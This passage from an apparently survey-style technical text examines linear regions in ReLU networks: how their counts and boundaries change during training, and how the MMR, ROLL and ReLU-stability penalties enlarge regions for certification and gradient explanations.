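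The word "few" in the title is relative to the exponential maximum. With 784 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and *T* set to 1, the formula gives roughly $10^{800}$, compared with a maximum of $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. For a network with fewer units than inputs, the theorem's bound is $2^N$, the trivial maximum. The count along a line is more useful for explanations, since it gives the typical distance between edges.

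The theorem can apply after training only if its constants stay moderate. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that there is no prior reason they must, so they tried to force the number of regions up. A network with three layers of 32 units should start with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in a two-dimensional input space. They trained it for 2,000 passes through the data to memorise random points with random labels, a task for which more regions should help. The count rose by only a small factor, and training failed when they gave it too many points. Scrambling the labels of MNIST digits also added only a few regions. These are small networks, but the results suggest that gradient descent rarely finds the constructions with exponentially many regions. Even so, a radius of order 1/*N* is very small when *N* is in the thousands or millions.

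### How regions near the data change during training

In Hanin and Rolnick's 20-epoch runs, the distance to the nearest edge first grew, then slowly shrank. They speculate that a network learns general patterns first and then fits smaller regions to individual examples.

Much longer training can reverse the shrinkage. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked local complexity, their measure of how many region edges lie close to an input. They usually take 25 random perpendicular directions and step 0.005 each way along them, which gives 50 points around the input. They then count, layer by layer, the units that are on at some points and off at others. The count is approximate because each layer distorts the neighbourhood, but the distortion was low for small steps.

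Humayun and colleagues trained one network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps, or 20,000 passes through the data. Local complexity around the digits fell, rose while the network was fitting them, and fell again from about step 10,000. Accuracy under attack began to improve around the same time, long after accuracy on clean test images had levelled off. Exact maps of a two-dimensional slice of the input space showed that the edges of the linear regions had gathered around the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the training digits. The researchers call this region migration. They also saw late robustness in convolutional networks, but have no theory of why the migration happens so late.

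An ordinary model can't be relied on to show this late gain in robustness. The networks in these experiments had no batch normalisation, and adding it to the convolutional ones removed or greatly delayed the gain. In a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet photo collection, local complexity kept rising throughout training. Most practitioners also stop training soon after test accuracy levels off.

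If migration gathers edges at the decision boundary, a borderline prediction will tend to have a smaller region than a confident one. Zhang and Wu's spheres are consistent with this, since regions on the boundary between a test image and the average image of another class were usually narrower than those around the test images. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) reports that, before training, a formula for random weights accurately predicts the number of switches along lines between held-out inputs. Training then changes that number very differently along lines within a class, lines between classes and lines away from the data.

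An earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with these findings. In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) found that edges tended to move away from training points within 20 epochs, but that balls around training points still contained more regions than balls around arbitrary points. This is weak evidence about larger models, because their counts are upper bounds and they used only images of two digits, shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels.

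### What local complexity says about steepness

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, put the idea on a firmer mathematical footing. They add a little Gaussian noise to the biases, compute the expected density of edges at each input, and average over the data. The result, LC, is approximately

$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2\;\rho_j(x)\;\mathbf{1}_j(x)\big],$$

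where $\rho_j(x)$ is the probability density for the noisy bias to put the switch of unit *j* exactly at *x*, and $\mathbf{1}_j(x)$ is 1 if the unit can affect the output there and 0 otherwise. A unit contributes most when its value is close to zero and its gradient is large, the same combination that makes $d_B$ small.

They then relate LC to total variation, TV, which they define as the average size of the output's gradient over the data. Rearranged, their bound is

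$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{\max_l C_l}{L\,c}\,\big(\mathrm{LC} + e\big),$$

where *L* is the number of layers, $C_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer *l*, *c* depends on the noise, and *e* collects error terms that are often small. With the constants fixed, having few edges near the data limits how steep the function can be there, which would help to explain why robustness arrives when edges leave. But the constants can change during training. If the later layers become steeper, LC can fall while TV rises, and Patel and Montúfar caution that their bound may not fully explain the dynamics. The bound also concerns only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't show that an explanation stays the same from one region to the next.

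In a digit classifier with four layers of 200 units, local complexity and total variation fell together late in training as robustness rose. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, typically gave lower local complexity.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) observed region migration in several kinds of network, including image transformers and the language model Pythia 160M. They checked robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. They attribute the migration to massive activations, a handful of internal values that grow far larger than the rest. If one entry of a layer's input is huge and a unit gives it enough weight, the unit's value is far from zero and its hyperplane is far from the input. Their theorem makes the strong assumption that every unit in every layer gives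 the huge entry that much weight.

An experiment tested the cause by setting the largest activations to zero and comparing the result with zeroing the same number of random ones. "Consistency" here is the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
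| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |

The rise in local complexity supports their explanation of region migration. The loss of consistency is harder to interpret because removing these values also lowers accuracy, which shows that it damages the models in general.

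### Neighbouring regions often have similar gradients

A tiny exact region would matter less if the gradient hardly changed at its edge. When only unit *j* switches on, the output's gradient changes by

$$\nabla f_{\text{after}} - \nabla f_{\text{before}} = a_j\nabla z_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's output. In the two-unit network of the previous section, crossing $x_2 = 0.2$ changed the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, −4), since one of only two units had switched. In a network with thousands of active units, a single one may account for very little of the gradient.

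Zhang and Wu tested this on 1,000 digits. From each digit they moved up to 0.2 in 100 random directions, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, and recorded every region they entered. In each region they took the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores and compared its direction with that at the starting point. The directions were highly similar, though slightly less so with batch normalisation. For these networks, the gradient's direction remains informative well beyond the region containing the starting point.

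This finding may not generalise far. Zhang and Wu chose only directions in which, according to the starting gradient, no class score changes, so they left out the directions that change the prediction fastest. Their similarity measure also ignores the gradient's length. They cite earlier work showing that the similarity falls rapidly as networks get deeper, until gradients at nearby inputs resemble white noise. One would then expect the sharp fluctuations that motivated SmoothGrad.

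The same experiments show that a region with a small radius can be very long. Without batch normalisation or dropout, Zhang and Wu could typically move 24 to 26 units from a test digit without leaving its region, in a space whose longest diagonal is 56. A single region contained inputs from an average of 8.8 of the ten predicted classes at the lower of two learning rates, and 1.1 at the higher rate. Hanin and Rolnick had expected that two inputs in the same region would rarely be assigned different classes. The single-direction checks described earlier are most useful for such long regions.

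Counting regions is also a poor way to measure how curved a function is. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) followed paths between slightly shifted copies of CIFAR images. Along each path they counted the regions and measured how far the network's output deviated from a straight line between the copies. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.15 and 0.27 across all their training settings. They also trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on images with 20% wrong labels. The number of regions rose steadily with width, but the deviation peaked at the width where the network could first fit every label, and then fell.

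So widening a network can shrink its exact regions while making the function smoother overall. Judged by $d_B$, explanations would then seem to get worse, even though they may hold over a longer distance. But Gamba and colleagues measured the deviation from a line joining two outputs, not from the gradient at one input, so their result doesn't directly show how far a gradient explanation holds.

### Smooth activations and attention

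Many current networks, including most transformers, have no exact linear regions. The GELU activation, a common replacement for ReLU, bends gradually around zero instead of changing slope at a single point. Attention, which combines information from different positions in a transformer, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the network is not piecewise linear even if every other unit is a ReLU. In general, the gradient of such networks changes as soon as the input moves, so $d_B$ has no direct equivalent.

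A tolerance can take the place of exactness. If the gradient of a smooth function changes by at most *M* per unit of distance near *x*, then

$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big| \le \tfrac12 M\|\delta\|_2^2,$$

so the explanation is accurate to within τ up to a distance of $\sqrt{2\tau/M}$. A reliable value of *M* is hard to compute for a large network, which is one reason to measure a departure scale directly instead.

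Local complexity still has some meaning in these networks, since the sign of a GELU unit's input shows which side of its bend the unit is on. Humayun and colleagues counted sign changes in a fully connected GELU network and in the GELU layers of a transformer, and saw much the same training dynamics as with ReLUs. But this count leaves out the curvature that attention adds, and having no sign changes nearby doesn't prove that the function is linear there. Zhang and Wu suggest defining "soft" regions in which every unit is close enough to linear, or replacing each smooth activation with a piecewise linear approximation. Soft regions need not be convex, so checking their corners or endpoints no longer guarantees anything about the points in between. A piecewise linear approximation restores the guarantees for the approximating network, but applying them to the original requires adding the approximation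 error.

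## Training that moves region boundaries away from the data: MMR and ROLL

The usual training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it doesn't directly control how close region boundaries are to the data. A penalty that grows as a boundary gets closer to a training example can address this. In 2019, Croce and colleagues published the maximum margin regularizer (MMR), which aims to make predictions easier to certify, and Lee and colleagues published a penalty for robust local linearity (ROLL), which aims to keep gradients constant over a larger area. Both start from the region radius $d_B$, the smallest value of $|z_j|/\|\nabla z_j\|$ over the hidden units, but they turn it into a training objective in different ways.

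### The MMR penalty

For a training input *x*, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

The first term is zero if the nearest edge of the region is at least $\gamma_B$ away, and it rises linearly to 1 as the edge reaches the input. The second term treats the linearised boundary distance $d_D$ in the same way, except that $d_D$ now has a sign, which comes from comparing the true class's score with that of its closest rival. For a misclassified input, $d_D$ is negative and the term exceeds 1. Without the sign, training could lower the penalty by pushing a misclassified input farther onto the wrong side of the boundary.

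The two-unit network used earlier has $d_B = 0.2$ and $d_D = 1$ at the origin. If both gammas are 0.5 and the true class is positive, the penalty is (1 − 0.2/0.5) + 0 = 0.6, all of it from the region-boundary term. If the true class is negative, $d_D$ is −1 and the penalty is 0.6 + 3 = 3.6.

The second term can miss a nearby decision boundary. In this example the real boundary is 0.437 away, closer than the target of 0.5, but the term is zero because the region's linear function puts the boundary at a distance of $d_D = 1$. The first term makes up for this. Suppose training moves the second unit's switch from $x_2 = 0.2$ to $x_2 = 0.5$. Then $d_B$ rises to 0.5 and the penalty becomes zero. The real boundary moves to a distance of $3/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.728$, although $d_D$ is still 1.

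The penalty falls only if the unit's hyperplane moves. Rescaling the unit doesn't reduce it, because multiplying the incoming weights and bias by ten makes both $z_j$ and its gradient ten times larger, which leaves the distance unchanged.

A network has hundreds or thousands of these hyperplanes, and moving only the nearest one at each step would be slow. In practice Croce and colleagues average over the $k_B$ nearest region hyperplanes and the $k_D$ nearest decision hyperplanes:

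$$k\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \frac{1}{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_B^i(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \frac{1}{k_D}\sum_{i=1}^{k_D}\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_D^i(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

where $d_B^i$ and $d_D^i$ are the distances to the *i*-th closest hyperplane of each kind. With $k_B = 2$, the penalty in the example is 0.3, since the other region hyperplane is a distance of 2 away and adds nothing. Moving many hyperplanes also helps any certification method that looks beyond a single region, because these methods work well only if most units stay on or stay off throughout the ball.

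The full training loss is the average of cross-entropy plus λ times this penalty. It has several settings:

- **The target distances $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$.** Equal values worked best, usually at 1.5 to 2 times the radius at which the researchers later tested robustness. Making $\gamma_D$ smaller than $\gamma_B$ puts more emphasis on the region edge and gives more inputs for which $d_D$ is the exact boundary distance.
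- **The numbers of hyperplanes $k_B$ and $k_D$.** During training, $k_B$ fell from 10% of the hidden units to 2%, so that the penalty gradually concentrated on the closest edges. The researchers set $k_D$ to the number of classes.
- **The weight λ.** It started at a tenth of its final value and rose over the first ten of 100 epochs, which made training more stable.

The researchers searched over λ and both gammas separately for every dataset and network design, so MMR required many training runs in addition to the extra computation for its loss.

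### What the region term adds

To see whether the first term matters, Croce and colleagues trained some networks with only the second. For each network, they then measured the average $\ell_2$ distance within which a separate verification method could prove that the class doesn't change, and the average distance at which an attack did change it. The true average distance to a change of class lies between the two. The networks below have ten hidden layers and 1,024 hidden units in total. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing.

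| Images | Penalty | Test error | Proved distance | Distance reached by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Both terms | 1.87% | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| | $d_D$ term only | 1.21% | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| German traffic signs | Both terms | 12.82% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | $d_D$ term only | 12.41% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Both terms | 11.73% | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| | $d_D$ term only | 10.32% | 0.13 | 1.15 |

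The region term raised the proved distance in all three cases, and in three other networks with one hidden layer. Its effect on the distance reached by attack was mixed. For the one-layer Fashion-MNIST network, that distance was 0.85 with both terms and 1.30 with the $d_D$ term alone. So the region term makes robustness easier to prove, but there is much less evidence that it makes the prediction itself more robust. Test error was also higher with the region term in five of the six networks.

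Someone who wants an explanation has a reason to keep the term, because penalising $d_D$ alone can give a network whose predictions stay the same over a long distance while its gradients change.

### Faster proofs and exact boundary distances

An exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming assigns a yes-or-no variable to each unit that might switch within the ball, then searches over the combinations. Other units need no variable, so larger regions should make the search faster. Croce and colleagues tested this on convolutional digit classifiers, using 1,000 test images, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 and a two-minute limit per image.

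The solver had two minutes for each of 1,000 images to either prove the prediction robust or find a perturbation that changed it. For the ordinary network, it took almost 2,000 minutes because it ran out of time on nearly every image. It settled about 1% of the images and proved none of them robust. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled 99.3% to 100% of the images. Increasing the penalty's weight λ helped up to a point, but raising it from 2 to 3 made the network less robust and the solver slower.

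Larger regions also make it more common for $d_D$ to be the exact distance to the decision boundary, which requires the boundary to be no farther away than the region's edge. After ordinary training the share of such test inputs never exceeded 1.12%. With MMR it depended heavily on the data and the network:

| Images | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 99.97% | 94.86% | 0.00% |
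| Fashion-MNIST | 11.22% | 9.90% | 0.09% |
| MNIST digits | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

(The text of the paper counts 12,596 of 12,630 traffic signs for the first entry, which is 99.73%.)

The low share on MNIST doesn't mean that MMR failed there. In the one-layer digit network, the distance that the input's own region could certify averaged 0.22, while the attack had to move the input an average of 1.69 to change its class. The edge of the region therefore nearly always comes before the decision boundary. The region is still large by ordinary standards, since the rule of thumb for a network with *N* hidden units puts the average distance to an edge at about 1/*N*, or 0.001 for this network's 1,024 units. In the traffic-sign network the regions are larger, at 0.69 or more on average, and the decision boundary is about as close.

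The exact case almost disappears for the convolutional networks, probably because they have many more units that can end a region, roughly 4,800 for a 28-by-28 image. MMR still made their predictions easier to certify. On MNIST, the average proved distance for the convolutional network rose from 0.04 to 0.38.

Where exact distances are available, they show how much longer than necessary an attack's perturbations can be. On the traffic signs, Croce and colleagues compared the exact distances with the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong and widely used method. The perturbations were at least 10% longer than necessary for 2,330 images, at least 20% longer for 1,145, and 235% longer in the worst case. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while computing the region-based distances took 1,701 seconds.

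On digits and traffic signs, gradient maps from the $\ell_\infty$ networks were sparser and more concentrated on the object after MMR than after ordinary training. But adversarial training had a similar effect, so one can't attribute the clearer maps to larger regions. The improvement was less clear on CIFAR-10, and all the maps were judged by eye.

### Penalising units that might switch

A closely related method aims directly at making the solver's problem easier. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call a unit stable at an input if it stays on, or stays off, throughout the ball of allowed perturbations. If every unit is stable, the whole ball lies in one linear region and $d_B$ is at least as large as the ball's radius.

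Their method uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$ on the value $z_j$ within the ball. A unit is certainly stable if both bounds have the same sign, which makes their product positive. The sign itself gives no useful gradient for training, so they use a smooth substitute:

$$\mathrm{RS}_j = -\tanh(1 + u_jl_j).$$

The loss approaches −1 for a unit that is safely stable and +1 for one whose bounds extend far on both sides of zero. In the two-unit network at the origin, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the second unit's bounds are −0.3 and −0.1, and its loss is −0.77. With a radius of 0.5, the bounds are −0.7 and 0.3, so the unit is unstable and its loss rises to −0.66.

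Interval bounds are never too narrow, so they identify every unstable unit, but they also misclassify some stable units as unstable, especially in deeper layers. In the third layer of the digit networks, simple interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable units by 128.5%. A tighter version that needs more memory reduced the overestimate to less than 36.8%.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, a strong version of the penalty reduced the number of unstable units to 16% of what the same training produced without it. Verification was 65 times faster, and test accuracy was one percentage point lower. With weaker penalties that lowered accuracy by less than half a point, Xiao and colleagues still verified MNIST networks 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

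Part of the gain in provable robustness comes only from faster verification. At the 8/255 radius on CIFAR-10, the share of images that the solver could prove robust within two minutes rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78% and clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The penalised network was probably no more robust, but the solver finished within the time limit more often.

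Simpler changes had already helped a solver prove robustness on a much larger share of test images. With an hour per image, the solver could prove an adversarially trained digit network robust on only 19% of 100 test images. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and then deleting very small weights raised this to 89.13% of all 10,000 test images, with two minutes per image. Sparse weights help the solver by removing variables from its equations, so this improvement is not evidence of larger linear regions.

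Croce and colleagues compared their method with these published results on the same convolutional design. The table gives robust error as a range, from the error that attacks achieved to the error that the verifiers could not rule out, at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST test error | MNIST robust error | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 robust error |
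|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0–100% | 24.63% | 91.0–100% |
| Adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0–100% | 27.04% | 52.5–88.5% |
| ReLU stability | 1.32% | 4.9–5.7% | 38.88% | 50.1–54.1% |
| MMR | 1.65% | 6.0% | 34.61% | 57.5–61.0% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 1.19% | 3.6% | 35.38% | 47.9–54.2% |

The fair comparison is between the third and last rows, since Xiao and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples. MMR did better on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it gave about the same guarantee with a lower test error. The ReLU stability results cover the full test sets, while the others cover only the first 1,000 images, so small differences mean little. Every method that made CIFAR-10 predictions provably robust raised the ordinary test error by at least ten percentage points.

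The two penalties also affect explanations differently. ReLU stability training reduces the number of units that can switch inside the ball, and each reduction helps a solver. But the gradient is guaranteed to be exact throughout the ball only if no unit can switch there. A network with 16% as many unstable units may still have a region boundary very close to the input.

### How ROLL relaxes the distance

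Lee and colleagues begin with the most direct objective, which rewards the region radius itself:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) - \lambda\min_j\frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla z_j\|_2}\Big].$$

This is difficult to optimise because the ratio grows without limit as a unit's gradient approaches zero, and because the minimum passes a training signal to only one unit at a time. MMR caps the ratio at $\gamma_B$, while ROLL replaces it with a smoother expression in four steps.

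1. **Fix the scale of each unit.** If we divide a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's function doesn't change. We can therefore choose the scale so that $|z_j| \ge 1$ for every training input. This works unless some training input lies exactly on an edge.
2. **Drop the numerator.** When $|z_j| \ge 1$, the ratio is at least $1/\|\nabla z_j\|_2$, so making this smaller quantity large is enough.
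3. **Remove the reciprocal and the square root.** The smallest $1/\|\nabla z_j\|_2$ is large when the largest $\|\nabla z_j\|_2^2$ is small, and the squared norm is easier to minimise.
4. **Turn the condition $|z_j| \ge 1$ into a penalty.** Violations now cost $C\max(0, 1 - |z_j|)$, where *C* sets their price.

The result for each unit is

$$\|\nabla z_j\|_2^2 + C\max(0,\ 1 - |z_j|).$$

This penalty has the form of the loss for a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its dividing line as far as possible from the data. It applies to region edges instead of boundaries between classes, so it needs no labels.

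Penalizing only the worst unit would again give a weak signal in a large network. Lee and colleagues therefore average the penalty over a chosen share of the units, starting with those that have the highest penalties. The best digit models averaged over all the units, which also made the results less sensitive to *C* and λ.

In the two-unit network at the origin, both gradients have length 1. With *C* = 1, the first unit's penalty is 1 and the second's is 1 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.8, for an average of 1.4. If we divide the second unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function and its edges stay where they are, but the second unit's penalty falls to 0.01 + 0.98 = 0.99. The relaxed penalty can therefore fall while $d_B$ stays the same, which can't happen with MMR.

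The relaxation still favours longer distances. If an edge is at distance *d* from a single input and we rescale its unit to make the penalty as small as possible, the penalty is

$$C - \tfrac14C^2d^2 \quad\text{for } d \le \sqrt{2/C}, \qquad \frac{1}{d^2} \quad\text{for larger } d.$$

Both expressions fall as *d* grows, but when the edge is very close, the first hardly changes with *d* unless *C* is large. It is therefore important to measure the region radius after training rather than rely on a falling penalty.

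In a two-dimensional test, Lee and colleagues compared the original distance objective with the relaxed one. The original enlarged the regions around the training points, while the relaxed version enlarged regions across the whole space. The relaxed version also gave a smoother decision boundary, with a central area where the gradient was zero. The formula makes this plausible, because once $|z_j|$ exceeds 1, the penalty depends only on the size of the gradient, however far the unit is from switching, and so it affects more than the nearest edges.

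### Estimating the penalty from a few features

The exact penalty requires the gradient of every hidden unit, which takes too much computation for large photographs, even with the frozen copy of the network described earlier.

When the average covers all *N* hidden units, the gradient part of the penalty is a plain sum of squares, and a random sample of features can estimate it:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|\nabla z_j\|_2^2 = \frac{D}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_k\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_k}\Big)^2\right],$$

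where *D* is the number of features and *k* is a feature picked uniformly at random. We average the bracket over $D'$ sampled features and multiply by $D/N$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and it takes $D' + 1$ forward passes through the frozen copy instead of $D + 1$. The other part of the penalty needs only the values $z_j$, which one ordinary forward pass supplies.

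This shortcut doesn't work for MMR, because MMR uses distances with the norm in the denominator, and an unbiased estimate of the squared norm does not give an unbiased estimate of those distances. MMR also has to rank the distances to find the nearest hyperplanes.

On MNIST, an ordinary training step took 0.0013 seconds, and a step with the full ROLL penalty and the frozen copy took about twenty times as long. With three sampled pixels out of 784, a step took 0.003 seconds, a little over twice the ordinary time, and Lee and colleagues found comparable accuracy and region radii.

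### Results for ROLL on digits, speech and photographs

The MNIST experiments used four hidden layers of 300 units. The researchers chose the settings with the largest median radius on validation images, once allowing no loss of accuracy and once allowing a loss of one percentage point. Distances in the table are $\ell_2$ radii on the test set, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | 25th percentile | Median | Largest | Distinct linear regions among 10,000 images |
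|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, *C* = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, *C* = 1 | 97% | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median radius grew about fifteenfold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about fiftyfold with a loss of one percentage point, but it started very small. In the ordinary network, changing one pixel by a single grey level already exceeds the median radius. A radius of 0.0297 allows one pixel to change by seven levels. But changing all 784 pixels by one level moves the image by 0.11, which is well beyond even the third network's median radius. A guarantee of this size covers rounding errors and tiny edits but doesn't cover the removal of a pen stroke.

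The last column shows that, as a side effect of ROLL, some test images shared a region, whereas each had its own after ordinary training. In the 98% model, all images in a shared region had the same label. In the 97% model, visually similar digits, such as a 1 and a 7, could share a region. The network can still classify them differently, since a linear function can give two inputs different scores. But each class score has the same gradient at both images, so a saliency map for "7" is the same for both.

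Lee and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to identify speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. The median $\ell_2$ radius rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at 98% accuracy, and to 0.0012 at 97%. They had no separate validation data and tuned the settings on the test set, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The gains were much smaller on photographs. For Caltech-256, a collection of images in 256 categories, the researchers started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, replaced its max-pooling layer with average pooling, and scaled the photographs to 299 by 299 pixels. They estimated the penalty from 360 of the 268,203 input values. Because computing exact region radii was infeasible, they measured gradient distortion, the sum of the absolute changes in the gradient of the true class score when the photograph changes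 by up to 8/256 per colour value. For each of 1,024 test photographs, they averaged the distortion over 8,000 random changes and also searched for the largest distortion.

| Measure | Ordinary training | ROLL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 80.8% |
| Average distortion, median photograph | 777 | 732 |
| Average distortion, most affected photograph | 3,667 | 2,652 |
| Worst distortion found, median photograph | 1,118 | 1,047 |
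| Worst distortion found, most affected photograph | 5,474 | 3,883 |

For the median photograph, average distortion fell by only 6%. The extreme cases improved by more than a quarter, so ROLL may help most where the gradient is least stable. Even the 6% is hard to interpret, because distortion isn't measured relative to the gradient's size. ROLL penalises large gradients in the hidden units. If this also shrank the output's gradient, distortion would fall even if the gradient's direction were no more stable.

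The worst-case search also shows that a prediction can be stable even when its gradient-based explanation is not. The changes chosen to distort the gradient as much as possible altered the predicted class for only 42 of the 1,024 photographs in the ordinary network and 40 in the ROLL network, so more than 95% of predictions stayed the same in each.

Part of the difficulty was that the network lost accuracy at a low penalty weight. The researchers increased λ until validation accuracy clearly dropped and settled on 0.001, whereas the digit models used a weight of 2. The two weights aren't strictly comparable, since the networks and inputs differ, but simply increasing the penalty would not have improved the photograph model.

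### Attempts to go further

There seems to be no published version of MMR or ROLL that works on substantially larger networks than these. Follow-up work has extended the methods in other directions.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) extends MMR to several norms at once, with a penalty that pushes region boundaries and decision boundaries away from the data in both the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Linear regions are convex, so a region that contains an $\ell_1$ ball and an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the same input also contains every line segment between them. Together, these segments cover a shape that contains a much larger $\ell_2$ ball than the union of the two balls does. For the MNIST radii of 1 in $\ell_1$ and 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, the $\ell_2$ radius is 0.316, compared with about 0.105 for the union.

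The researchers trained convolutional networks on the same four image datasets as before. Only their method gave a useful guarantee against all three kinds of perturbation on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it guaranteed a robust error of at most 64.6%, while most rival methods could guarantee nothing. But its ordinary test error was 46.96%, compared with 34.61% for MMR in the $\ell_\infty$ norm alone.

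Fromherz and colleagues tested MMR independently and used it on deeper networks. Their method searches region by region, so nearby internal region boundaries slow it down, and adversarial training doesn't keep inputs away from these boundaries. With MMR, the median time to search an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.25 was 0.057 seconds for a Fashion-MNIST network with 20 layers of 100 units, and none of the 100 test inputs reached the two-minute limit. For an adversarially trained digit network with only three layers of 40 units, 37 inputs did. The difference is large, although the comparison isn't controlled because the networks classify different kinds of images.

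For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Fromherz and colleagues switched to ReLU stability training because it allowed stronger regularisation. The search then took a median of 0.058 seconds and reached a result for all 100 inputs. Only 27% of the inputs were both correctly classified and provably robust at a radius of 0.1, which the researchers attribute partly to lower accuracy.

Larger networks trained for ReLU stability were also harder to verify. When Xiao and colleagues trained a larger digit network for a radius of 0.3, its accuracy under attack was 93.25%, slightly higher than the small network's 92.05%. But the share of images they could prove robust fell from 80.68% to 59.60% because the solver took longer.

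Later work in this line has mostly aimed at faster computation. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports one network in which more than half the units stayed stable at a radius of 0.3, while competing methods left almost none stable. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, applies similar penalties to networks that stand in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. The penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude and kept accuracy competitive. They cover the entire input domain instead of a ball around each example. A unit that is stable over the whole domain adds no non-linearity to the network, so too much stability must limit what the network can fit. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) found a similar trade-off for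 ordinary regularisation, which made solvers faster but lowered accuracy when it was too strong.

### Choosing between them

For a small network and a stated radius, MMR is the better-supported choice. The researchers didn't test MMR and ROLL on the same networks, but their MNIST results differ enough to be informative. The ten-layer MMR network had a test error of 1.87%, and the distance that a single region could certify averaged 0.31. In the ROLL network with 98% accuracy, the largest radius of any test image was 0.107. The MMR figure accounts for the limits on pixel values, which typically lengthens such distances by about a fifth, far too little to explain the gap. MMR also works for any $\ell_p$ norm and directly supports a guarantee about the prediction.

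ROLL is more practical when the input has too many features to compute every hidden unit's gradient. It doesn't need labels, so it can also use unlabelled examples. Judging by Caltech-256, its benefit at that size is modest, and the result is hard to verify because the exact radius is also impractical to compute. ReLU stability training is an alternative if the only aim is to certify predictions with a solver, but it is less useful to someone who needs a single valid gradient.

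The training loss is a poor measure of success for any of these penalties. A better test is to compute $d_B$ on held-out inputs, in the norm and at the scale that matter for the explanation, and compare its distribution with the one for an ordinarily trained network. The median is more informative than the mean if a few regions are very large. One should also check accuracy, preferably for each class. Counting the test inputs that share a region, and checking whether they belong to different classes, can show that the penalty is too strong before accuracy falls much. If finding exact radii takes too much computation, one should at least check that the drop in gradient distortion is large relative to the size of the gradient.

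Both methods require retraining, so neither can improve an explanation of a model that is already in use. The retrained network is a different model and may rely on different features, even if its accuracy is the same. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) similarly points out that a proof for a modified network doesn't apply to the original. Its method leaves the network unchanged and looks for units that are already stable in parts of the ball, which speeds up proofs but does not enlarge any region.

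MMR and ROLL apply only to piecewise linear networks. Of the six image models that *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates, only ResNet101 is piecewise linear, so applying either penalty to the other five would require changing their architectures first.

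## GloRo Nets: certifying predictions with a global Lipschitz bound

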